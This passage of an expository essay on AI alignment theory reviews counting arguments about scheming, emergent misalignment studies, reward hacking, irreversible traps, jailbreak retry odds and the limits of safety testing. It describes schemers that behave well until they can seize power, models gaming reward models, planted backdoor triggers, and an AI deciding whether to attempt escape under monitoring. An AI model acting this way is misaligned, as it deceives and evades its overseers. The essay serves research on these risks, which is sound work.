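A commenter on the post objected that human-friendly goals occupy a tiny part of almost any space of goals, unless the space is defined using very specific information. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it with an argument about DNA. Very few of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce anything with legs, but evolution produced legs without much difficulty. Nobody knows how hard it is to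 set up a selection process that reliably produces AI systems that don't kill us. The author accepts that counts provide some evidence, but thinks they provide less the further they are from how developers train systems.

But rejecting the principle of indifference altogether is awkward. Carlsmith asked Belrose and Pope about a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. With no other evidence, it seems sensible to give each resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be one. He would find their criticism more convincing if they could explain why something like indifference works in this case but not for schemers.

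The philosopher Michael Huemer answers such paradoxes by applying indifference only to the most fundamental variables, those that explain the others. Belrose and Pope don't accept this, and they argue that it wouldn't save the counting argument anyway. For that, a model would need a separate component for its goal, which explains its behaviour and could hold any goal while the rest of the model computes how to achieve it. They think training is unlikely to produce such a component, because keeping a model ready for every possible goal is inefficient. On their view, a model learns many habits suited to particular contexts, and "goal" is a name people give to a pattern in those habits.

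They illustrate the difference with a hospital's planning system, which asks a language model for many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Although the system's goal could be described as avoiding lawsuits, they expect that with a very large number of plans to choose from, it would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever, rather than ingenious schemes to prevent lawsuits. Carlsmith replied that when someone books a flight because they want to go to New York, that goal explains their behaviour in an ordinary sense. If future AI systems plan as people do, he argues, it makes little difference whether a philosopher calls their goals fundamental. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis about systems that have goals only in a loose sense.

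Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference removes a reason to think the probability is high, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. An estimate this low needs evidence about what training favours.

### Bad networks that training does not find

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new cases, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why overfitting is rare. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by deliberately producing such networks. They used a method they call poisoning, which trains a network to give right answers on the training examples and wrong answers on a second set of examples from the same source. They then tested the networks on examples from neither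 set.

| Task | Training accuracy, both methods | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes of points in a spiral | perfect or nearly so | 98.5% | below 53% |
| House numbers in photographs | 100% | 97.1% | 28.2% |

On the spiral task, where guessing would score 50%, Huang and colleagues found poisoned networks close to every point they checked along the path of ordinary training, so gradient descent passed many bad solutions before reaching a good one.

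Their explanation depends on the volume of the region around each solution. Each setting of a network's parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and each solution sits in a region of settings that fit the training data almost as well. The regions around good solutions are wider, and with so many dimensions, a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. In a network with 269,722 parameters, like one in their paper, a region that is 10% wider in every direction has more than 10^11,000 times the volume. They estimate that the good regions in the house-number task are at least 10^10,000 times as large as the bad ones, so a search that moved through the space at random would almost certainly end up in a good region.

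So counting parameter settings can favour generalisation even though counting functions favours overfitting. The result also depends on the kind of model. On the image collection CIFAR-10, a network with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369 both fitted the training images perfectly, but the network got 92% of the test images right and the linear model 49%. Huang and colleagues also trained another network with 13 optimisation methods, and it generalised far better than the linear model every time. They infer that the bias towards generalisation comes largely from the network and the data, and less from the particular optimisation method.

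Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, repeated the poisoning experiment on other image tasks and again found that poisoned solutions generally occupied much less volume. But they also found a case in which volume favours the wrong solution. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. All three networks fitted the smallest set of 600 images, and those trained on more data did much better on new digits. Yet training on only the 600 images never produced a network that did as well, because the solutions that generalised poorly occupied by far the most volume. Adding data shrank their volume faster than that of the solutions that generalised well, until the latter occupied the most.

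These volumes are rough estimates. Fan and colleagues measured how far they could move from a solution in 500 random directions before the fit deteriorated, and a few unusually long directions can dominate the result. The pattern didn't hold in two simpler tasks, but in the image tasks the differences were much larger than the likely errors. A preference for large regions therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. The 600 images left too many wrong answers open, and a developer may be in a similar position if their data contain no cases where the intended goal conflicts with some other goal.

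### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose version of the argument Carlsmith discusses, objected on LessWrong that the parody counts functions, which he thinks is never sound. He says one should instead count the programs or parameter settings that implement the functions, weighted by a prior as close as possible to the one training uses.

For example, suppose there are 60 yes-or-no questions, and a learner sees the answers to ten. A simple pattern gives all 60 answers, and a program that computes it takes 20 bits. A program that looks up the answers in a table takes 80 bits, 20 for the lookup and one for each stored answer. We can then count all programs that are 100 bits long, where the bits a program doesn't need can take any value.

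| | Functions that fit the ten answers | Bits needed for each | 100-bit programs for each | 100-bit programs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 20 | 2^80 | 2^80 |
| Lookup table | 2^50 | 80 | 2^20 | 2^70 |

Lookup tables vastly outnumber the pattern when we count functions, but when we count programs, those that compute the pattern outnumber those that store lookup tables by 1,024 to 1. Each further training answer doubles this ratio, because every table has to store that answer, while the pattern already produces it. Counting programs, the argument correctly predicts that learners generalise.

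A schemer, however, works out the training answers, as an honest model does, because giving them serves its goal. More training examples therefore don't count against it as they do against a lookup table, which has to store the answers. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's post put the point in terms of simplicity, arguing that a program that reads its goal from whatever bits happen to be in memory is shorter than one that specifies a particular goal, and that nearly any goal it read there would be one nobody wanted.

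It is still unclear which kind of model is more common. Suppose all the candidates know the same things about the world, and 20 bits specify each model's goal. An honest model needs one particular setting of those bits. A schemer can have almost any setting, but needs b additional bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to good behaviour in training. The ratio of schemers to honest models is then about 2^(20−b) to 1. If b is 10, schemers outnumber honest models by about 1,024 to 1, and if b is 30, the ratio is reversed.

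Nobody has measured b. A critic in the same exchange similarly objected that "more parameter settings produce schemers than honest models" is an empirical claim that could easily be false, and asked to see the calculation. Hubinger agreed that the calculation should be based on mathematical models of real networks, but said it is hard to connect such low-level descriptions with a high-level property like deception. His reply therefore saves the form of the argument, but such a count requires facts about training that are still missing.

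Carlsmith roughly compares the parameters a schemer saves by having a simpler goal with the extra computation it needs. If a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to pick one. At one bit per parameter, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion, so a simpler goal saves almost nothing. Suppose a schemer needs ten steps of reasoning to decide to behave well, in a model that can perform 10,000 steps for each input. It would then use 0.1% of its computation on something that earns no reward by itself. Carlsmith guesses from this that training pressure works against schemers overall. He adds that the comparison may not hold for models with some form of memory, which don't need to make the decision again each time. Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so ten steps would take up relatively little of their computation.

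### What generalisation shows about schemers

Carlsmith also denies that the failure of the overfitting argument is a reason to be confident that training avoids schemers. Suppose a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and Bob ate at one of them on Saturday. A Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. You then learn that last week Bob also chose between 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Counting venues would have led you to guess wrongly that he went to a cinema, but that gives you little reason to be confident that he didn't eat at a Chinese restaurant.

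To learn something about the restaurant, you would need to know why Bob chose golf and whether the same reason applies to food. Likewise, if training avoids overfitting because it favours models with some property X, we need to know whether schemers have X too. If X is "behaves the same way on training data and test data", a schemer may well have it, because it pursues the same goal by the same reasoning in both. If X is simplicity, we need to know whether schemers are simple.

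I think the overfitting case should reduce confidence in counts somewhat more than the example of Bob suggests. Both counting arguments are forecasts about gradient descent, and one of them was wrong by a factor with millions of digits, whereas Bob's tastes in food and leisure may be unrelated. Still, Carlsmith is right that the evidence against overfitting isn't directly evidence against scheming. Ordinary test data expose a poisoned network at once because it gives wrong answers, but a schemer answers the same questions correctly, particularly if it can tell a test from real use. We would therefore expect high test accuracy whether or not a model is scheming.

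Belrose and Pope say that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues show that it could escape. This is some evidence that training selects against schemers, but useful models also learn to react drastically to small changes. Adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse what a model should do, and language models handle that well most of the time. Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to carry out. This argument is weaker now that models can write such chains down.

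They also parody the simplicity argument. A network could give the same answer to every question outside its training data, which is simpler than answering them properly, so a bias towards simplicity should lead to overfitting. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different rule is not simple. I agree. His reply also counts against the crudest picture of a misaligned model, one that tells the truth until an arbitrary date, but not against a schemer that follows a single rule throughout, such as "do whatever will get the most paperclips in the end".

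### Measuring the bias

Researchers can measure which functions a neural network tends to compute before any training. Chris Mingard and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023, journal version 2025), using small networks that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. With seven inputs there are 2^128 such functions, so a uniform draw would almost never produce a particular simple one, such as "always no". But when the researchers set a network's parameters at random, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. They found this bias strong enough to offset the vastly greater number of complex functions.

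Combining these frequencies, as a prior, with the training data predicted quite accurately which functions networks would learn by gradient descent. Choosing the random starting parameters differently can weaken the preference for simplicity. The bias therefore depends on how networks are built and trained, and developers can change it. Its strength also varies, and Goldblum and colleagues found only a very slight preference for simple sequences in untrained GPT-2 models.

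Carlsmith warns that some theoretical results on this subject show less than they seem to. One, the Levin bound, implies that a function's probability falls exponentially as its shortest description gets longer. But any prior can count as a preference for simplicity in a suitably chosen language, so "networks prefer simple functions" may be true by definition. He finds experiments more informative when they measure simplicity independently, for instance by how well a compression program can shorten a function's list of outputs.

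These experiments show that training has a definite bias and that giving equal weight to every model that fits the data describes it badly. But none of them involves a network with goals, and extending the results to scheming would require knowing how complex a schemer is by the measure that training favours.

### When the wrong rule fits

Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran an early experiment that is closer to the question because it involved something like a goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent was still good at moving through the level but used that skill for the wrong purpose.

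A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post emphasises that putting the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. An enormous number of strange rules also fit the mixed levels and fail elsewhere, but the agent learned to go for the coin. Training seems to have selected a fairly simple rule both times, and a few well-chosen examples determined whether it was the right one. The developers could choose those examples because they knew which two rules to separate and could easily build levels in which the rules conflict. Nobody can safely do the same for "help people" and "help people until it is possible to seize power", which conflict only when a model really could seize power or believes that it could.

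Language models can also learn a much broader rule than their examples require. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no harmful answers to those questions. The narrow rule "write insecure code" would have fitted the training examples equally well.

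In a comparison, the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly harmful. The most natural explanation is that the original examples strengthened a general tendency to act against the user, while the altered ones gave the model an innocent reason to write the code. Counting the functions that fit the code would not have predicted this difference.

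In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why training favours the broad rule. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced the broad solution, which fitted the examples better for a given amount of change to the parameters and held up better when the parameters were randomly disturbed. This resembles Huang and colleagues' finding that training favours wide regions, except that here the favoured solution was the harmful one.

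These models were not schemers, since they gave their harmful answers openly. But the experiments are the right type of evidence for the dispute about scheming, because they compare two rules that fit the same examples and show which one training selects, and why. Carlsmith recommends similar research on schemers, including deliberately training models to have schemer-like goals and studying when models start to understand that they are in training. Such results could greatly raise or lower his 25% estimate, or Belrose and Pope's 0.1%. Listing more goals that would motivate scheming could not do this, because it would not show how likely training is to produce each one.

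## What changes when something selects the environment

Training does not search for dangerous models, but a trained system may search through many actions, and an attacker may search through many prompts. Such a search can find a one-in-a-million case every time.

### A search through a million actions

Suppose a system can choose among a million actions, each worth between 0 and 10 points, and a program rates them. Every rating is correct except one: a flaw in the program gives a worthless action a rating of 11. The average error is 11 millionths of a point, so someone who checked a small random sample of ratings would almost certainly find no mistakes. The error would rarely matter if the system picked actions at random, but if it picked the action with the highest rating, it would choose the worthless one every time.

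| How the system chooses | Chance that it takes the flawed action |
|---|---|
| Picks one action at random | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Picks at random from the highest-rated 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Draws 1,000 actions at random and takes the highest-rated | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rates all million and takes the highest-rated | certain |

The last system searches for high ratings, whether they come from real merit or from error, so it can favor errors that raise ratings without being hostile to anyone.

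Small random errors do less damage. Suppose the true values and the rating errors are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-rated of a million actions then has a rating about 6.9 points above average, but a true value only about 3.4 points above. The rating is badly inflated, but the action is still very good. A search becomes dangerous when an error is large enough to lift a bad action's rating above every accurate rating, and the average error doesn't show whether such an error exists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about rewards learned from people's judgements. Even if a learned reward is accurate on average over the comparisons people made, optimisation can concentrate on the responses it overrates most.

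### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

Developers usually train a system on a reward that stands in for what they really want. Such a proxy can go wrong in odd ways. In a racing game, for instance, a boat learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this cannot happen. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

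J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the two functions. Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement under the first function and is a loss under the second.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower with the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

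The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected value of 0.5 under both reward functions. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

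The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so we can picture policies as points on a map and a reward function as a slope across it. If one slope rises to the north and another to the north-east, a short step west-north-west goes up the first and down the second. There is such a step unless both slopes rise in exactly the same direction. If policies can be random, a designer can always take the step by changing their probabilities slightly. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still have room for small steps.

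A finite set of policies is different because the points are separate, so a small step may land on none of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful safe proxy always exists for such a set. They start from the true reward and turn its slope until two policies tie, stopping before any pair changes places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from their statement of the theorem, that the points must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a slope can only keep the original order, reverse it or make everything equal, so there is no useful proxy in between.

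So the guarantee that a safe proxy exists depends entirely on the restriction on policies. The proof constructs that proxy from the true reward, which the developers don't have, so they can't use it to check whether their own proxy is safe. The restriction also fits current systems poorly, because a language model picks its words at random according to probabilities that training changes by small amounts. Developers who allowed only a short list of fixed policies would also give up any better policy that wasn't on the list.

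A guarantee that covers very few policies is easier to obtain but weaker. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, the one that does best under the repaired proxy and a reference policy. This helps someone choosing between those two, but the guarantee doesn't cover other policies that training might pass through or stop at.

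*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition of hacking is too strict, and Skalse and colleagues concede much of the point. Under their definition, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty and solves climate change, even though an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. The definition also treats a trivial loss and a catastrophe alike. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they cite experiments with hand-made proxies in which optimisation led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem therefore does not show how often, or how badly, optimising a particular proxy goes wrong.

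### How learned rewards fail in practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes language-model experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against an imperfect reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) and judged the results with a stronger one. With enough optimisation, scores from the stronger model could fall. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they generated n answers and kept the one the imperfect model scored highest.

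The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between proxy and true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. It also reports a proof that, for a broad class of methods similar to keeping the best of n answers, results must first improve and then decline. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less than the one before.

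Later experiments show that systems trained to seek reward can exploit flaws in how it is scored. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports on models trained against graders that score each step of a chain of reasoning. The scores became nearly perfect while the accuracy of the answers stagnated, and some of the gain in score came from changes in style. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, and the language model exploited this until training collapsed.

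*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that learned to avoid committing to an answer. Its training reward depended on surface features of the text and did not penalize failing to answer, so vague responses earned the most reward. The share of responses in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. Training also inflated a diagnostic score that the researchers had meant to detect models that look competent while becoming less useful. The study is small, with 84 test cases, but it is a reason not to assume that a second proxy will catch the failures of the first.

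Proxies can still be useful. In the typical pattern, the true reward rises before it falls, so moderate optimisation helps. Developers therefore often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Skalse and colleagues mention a related idea, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-rated few per cent of options instead of taking the highest-rated one. In the example with a million actions, picking from the top 1% reduces the chance of taking the flawed action from certainty to 1 in 10,000. The system gives up some quality, and if it makes 10,000 such decisions a day, it will still take the flawed action about once a day.

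A system that plans ahead can also exploit errors in its own predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if the set of policies has room for small steps, a flawed model of the world will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, except in trivial cases or when its errors leave the order of all policies unchanged. Here, finite sets don't come with a guarantee that a useful safe model exists. But the paper also proves a positive result about larger reversals. Let rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. The model and reality never disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction as long as the planner looks no further ahead than

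H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] steps.

If ε is 1, which is the most a planner can earn in one step, a model with errors of up to 1% is safe in this sense for 11 steps, and a model with errors of up to 0.01% is safe for 101 steps. Planning about ten times as far requires a model 100 times as accurate. The bound allows for the worst possible pair of policies, so it holds however hard the planner searches.

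### Mistakes that allow no second attempt

Selection is one reason to take the worst case seriously. Irreversible mistakes are another, and they matter even if nothing is searching for them.

Suppose an agent has to open one of two doors every day. One earns it a point and lets it return the next day. The other drops it into a pit, where it stays forever and earns nothing. The agent has no way to tell beforehand which is which. As with the robot that could shower or bake cakes, there are two mirror-image worlds, and any policy has at least an even chance of choosing wrongly in one of them. Over 1,000 days, it would lose at least 500 points on average in that world. If the wrong door instead earned nothing but let the agent return the next day, the agent could open either door, learn from the result and lose at most one point.

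Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example of this kind to explain a gap in the theory. Most proofs that a reinforcement learner performs well assume either that the environment has no such traps or that the learner can start again after each episode. The second assumption is reasonable for a game but not for a spacecraft or a surgical operation, unless a simulation can reproduce everything that matters. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to learn sufficiently general environments under these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

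Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a stronger result of this type in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that must eventually act optimally, from wherever they have ended up, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. With probability 1, such an agent is either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means it permanently loses the ability to bring about its own destruction, which an advanced agent in the real world would normally have. The theorem assumes that the agent's actual world offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever.

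The proof depends on a lemma that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has jumped off a cliff four times, with bad results. In some possible environment that has looked exactly the same so far, a fifth jump brings maximal reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent must jump again. The same reasoning applies after every later jump, so the agent never stops trying. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and that chance falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

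Cohen and colleagues think an agent can reasonably leave a possibility untested, even though it then can't rule out that it is missing something wonderful. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he never tested. In one of their examples, an agent can take a safe reward of ½ at every step or try an alternative that might start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the alternative is so unlikely ever to give that reward that another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so an agent that maximises expected reward stops exploring. Because stopping might be a mistake, the agent can't have the guarantee.

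The theorem thus counts against trying to build an agent that is optimal in every possible environment, not against learning agents in general. A designer can avoid the result by accepting that the agent may miss some opportunities. But the theorem doesn't identify which opportunities are safe to take, and the two-door example shows that an agent without prior knowledge cannot work this out.

Kosoy supplies the knowledge through an advisor. At each step the agent can act itself or let the advisor act and watch what it does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. It can otherwise be quite poor, and in an environment without traps, an advisor that acted at random would qualify. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the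 agent still considers. In the example with two doors, the doors look the same in both worlds, so the agent lets the advisor go first. If the advisor opens the left door, the agent can discard the hypothesis that the left door is fatal, because the advisor would never open a fatal door.

Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss per step approaches zero as its planning horizon grows, and that it rarely needs to ask for help. If the horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on average loss falls to a tenth and the number of requests grows about tenfold. The proof covers finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that works in more general environments and explores only by deferring to a mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers.

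Both proposals depend on someone who knows enough to avoid traps. A pilot can fill that role for an agent learning to fly, but nobody has experience of running an economy with superhuman AI systems. Having a person veto dangerous actions as they come up may not be enough. Cohen and colleagues warn that in a complex environment, a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger if an agent proposes one. An agent that relies on vetoes might therefore carry out a sequence it would have avoided by copying the mentor's own choices.

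### Whether the limits also bind attackers

Attackers have to search too, and some impossibility results apply to them as much as to developers. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, make this argument for language models. They treat a model's response to a forbidden request as a series of predictions, one for each word or piece of a word, and count a mistake wherever it differs from the safest response the model could give. For a set of safe responses, there is a smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee not to exceed. Computer scientists have proved that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, no efficient program can calculate this number in general, even approximately.

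Spelda and Stritecky derive what they call safety symmetry from this. Responsible users and attackers will both find it hard to predict how many mistakes a model will make if they can only prompt it and look up which words occur in which safe responses. Spelda and Stritecky think this symmetry favours responsible users, because developers can test and repair a model while attackers cannot break it in a predictable way.

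Spelda and Stritecky also describe where the symmetry fails. An attacker who knows the safe response can work against it directly. In one test, they gave GPT-4o a hint that stated the opposite of the safe answer, and the model based its reply on the hint. An attacker who helps to label the training data can plant a trigger word that unlocks harmful responses, which auditors then struggle to find because they don't know what to look for. Publishing the safe responses would also remove the protection, so Spelda and Stritecky suggest that developers gather people's preferences in public but train the model on a private set of responses derived from those preferences.

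Even where those conditions hold, the protection is limited. The proof that the number of mistakes is hard to approximate uses specially constructed sets of responses, and Spelda and Stritecky do not prove that ordinary safety training produces such sets. Guerzhoy made a similar criticism of the proof that human-like AI is too hard to learn. More importantly, an attacker doesn't need to predict the number of mistakes, because they can try attacks one by one without knowing how many will work. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible.

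An attacker needs only one success and can often retry. Suppose a random variation of a forbidden request gets past a model's safeguards once in 10,000 attempts. Someone with a single attempt will almost certainly fail. A program that sends 50,000 variations has a better than 99% chance of success if the attempts are independent, without having to predict which one will work. The developer can also search for variations that succeed and fix the safeguards to block them. If these fixes block 99% of the successful variations, the attacker needs about 100 times as many attempts. That will stop a person typing by hand, but perhaps not a program that can send millions of requests.

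Unpredictability protects the developer best when failed attempts have serious consequences for the attacker. If the company closes an account after three suspicious requests, each account gives the attacker only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. This protection is weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere, and Spelda and Stritecky note that prompts which break one model often work on others. A misaligned AI system inside a laboratory could be in a weaker position than an outside attacker if developers would notice a failed escape and shut the system down. Uncertainty about how they monitor it may then deter it from trying. This works only if the system can neither practise unnoticed nor recognise tests and wait for a real opportunity.

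### The same error rate in three uses

Worst-case theorems therefore matter mainly where something selects for bad cases or where a mistake can't be undone. Whether they matter for a given program can depend on how it is used. Suppose an image classifier is wrong about one picture in 10,000. If it sorts holiday photographs, nobody is looking for the pictures it gets wrong, and the owner can easily move a misplaced one, so a theorem that every classifier fails on some set of pictures is no reason to change anything.

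If the same classifier blocks illegal images on a website, some users will alter their pictures until one gets through. The figure of one in 10,000 came from ordinary pictures and no longer applies to the ones the classifier receives. Its operators need to know how many attempts a determined user can make and how quickly they would notice.

If the classifier controls a valve that could destroy a chemical plant, perhaps nobody is trying to fool it, and a low error rate still makes disaster less likely. With ten decisions a year, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean one disaster in 1,000 years on average. The owner of the photographs could confirm the error rate by letting the classifier make mistakes, but the engineers can't do that at the plant. They need evidence from elsewhere that the rate applies to the plant, or a second safeguard that closes the valve when the classifier is wrong.

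## What a passed test shows

Before connecting their classifier to the valve, the engineers at the chemical plant could test it on 3,000 recorded images whose correct labels they know. If it makes no mistakes, they can put a statistical upper bound on its failure rate without a prior over possible environments, as long as the images are independent draws from the conditions in which the classifier will work.

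### What 3,000 clean tests prove

A system that fails in a share p of cases passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For n = 3,000, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.1%, and lower when p is higher. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit for n tests is 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 10 million uses | Chance that the tests include a one-in-a-million trigger |
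|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 | 95% |

A system that passes 3,000 tests could still fail up to 10,000 times in 10 million uses. If a trigger for dangerous behaviour appears in one in a million cases, 3,000 tests will almost certainly miss it.

The 95% confidence in this limit describes the testing procedure. Whatever a system's true failure rate, there is at most a 5% chance that it will pass all the tests and lead the testers to a false claim. The limit is therefore compatible with Wolpert's theorem. If every labelling of situations as safe or unsafe is equally likely, a system that has passed 3,000 tests still has a 50% chance of failing in the next new situation, but the chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row is only about 1 in 10^903.

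The probability that a system is safe, given that it has passed, depends on the prior probability that it is safe. Suppose a laboratory runs 3,000 tests on each of 1,000 systems, of which 990 fail on average once in 1,000 uses and ten never fail. About 49 of the flawed systems will pass every test, along with the ten that never fail, so about 83% of the systems that pass are flawed.

Testers can also weaken the result without noticing. If they write 100 prompts and reword each one 30 times, and the rewordings of a prompt always succeed or fail together, they have in effect run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%. Or they may test 20 versions of a system and release one that passes. If every version fails once in 1,000 uses, each has a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

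### When the tests differ from use

All of this assumes that the tests resemble use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study what happens when they don't. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of one group of users and then has to work for a new user. For a filter h, they prove that

error of h on the new email ≤ error of h on the old email + ½d + λ.

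The quantity d measures how different the old and new email are with respect to the class of filters that h belongs to. Two filters in the class may disagree more often on one kind of email than on the other, and ½d is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair. The quantity λ is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new email that any single filter in the class achieves.

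Suppose the filter misclassifies 1% of the old email, ½d is 10% and λ is 2%. Then its error on the new email is at most 13%, though it may be much lower.

Testers can estimate d without knowing the right answers for the new email. They train another classifier to tell old messages from new ones, and the worse it does, the smaller d is. But λ depends on the right answers for the new email. Similarly, a developer with many unlabelled user requests can measure how much they differ from the tests, but still has to assume that one rule could handle both.

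The estimate of d also becomes useless for very flexible classes, because the theorem's allowance for sampling error grows with the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million, this allowance alone exceeds 100% unless the testers have hundreds of millions of unlabelled examples from each setting.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no algorithm can guarantee success without both a small d and a small λ, unless it gets labelled examples from the new setting or makes some further assumption. Many researchers had relied on the assumption that each input has the same right answer in both settings, but that is not enough.

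A version of one of their examples uses a machine with a dial numbered from 1 to 1,000. Testers try only the odd settings, which are all safe, but operators will use only the even settings, which are all dangerous. Each setting has the same right answer whoever uses it. The candidate rules all have the form "dangerous below setting t, safe from t upwards". Odd and even settings alternate along the dial, so they look almost identical to rules of this form, and d is tiny. The class contains a perfect rule for the odd settings and another for the even ones. But no single rule does well on both, so λ is large, and the rule that fits the tests is wrong about practically every setting that operators will use.

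Giving more weight to the cases that look most like expected use may not repair a test. The same paper describes pairs of tasks with identical training data in which this reweighting greatly reduces the error in one task and greatly increases it in the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also presents the problem using two worlds that training data can't distinguish, because they differ only on inputs that never occur in training. Training a network to represent old and new inputs in similar ways can't supply labels that the old data never contained.

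### Recognising unfamiliar cases

If tests can't cover unfamiliar situations, a system could still try to recognise them and ask for help. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible. The learner trains only on familiar examples, but in use it has to classify familiar inputs correctly and flag everything else. It succeeds if its performance approaches that of the best detector in the class it chooses from as the number of training examples grows.

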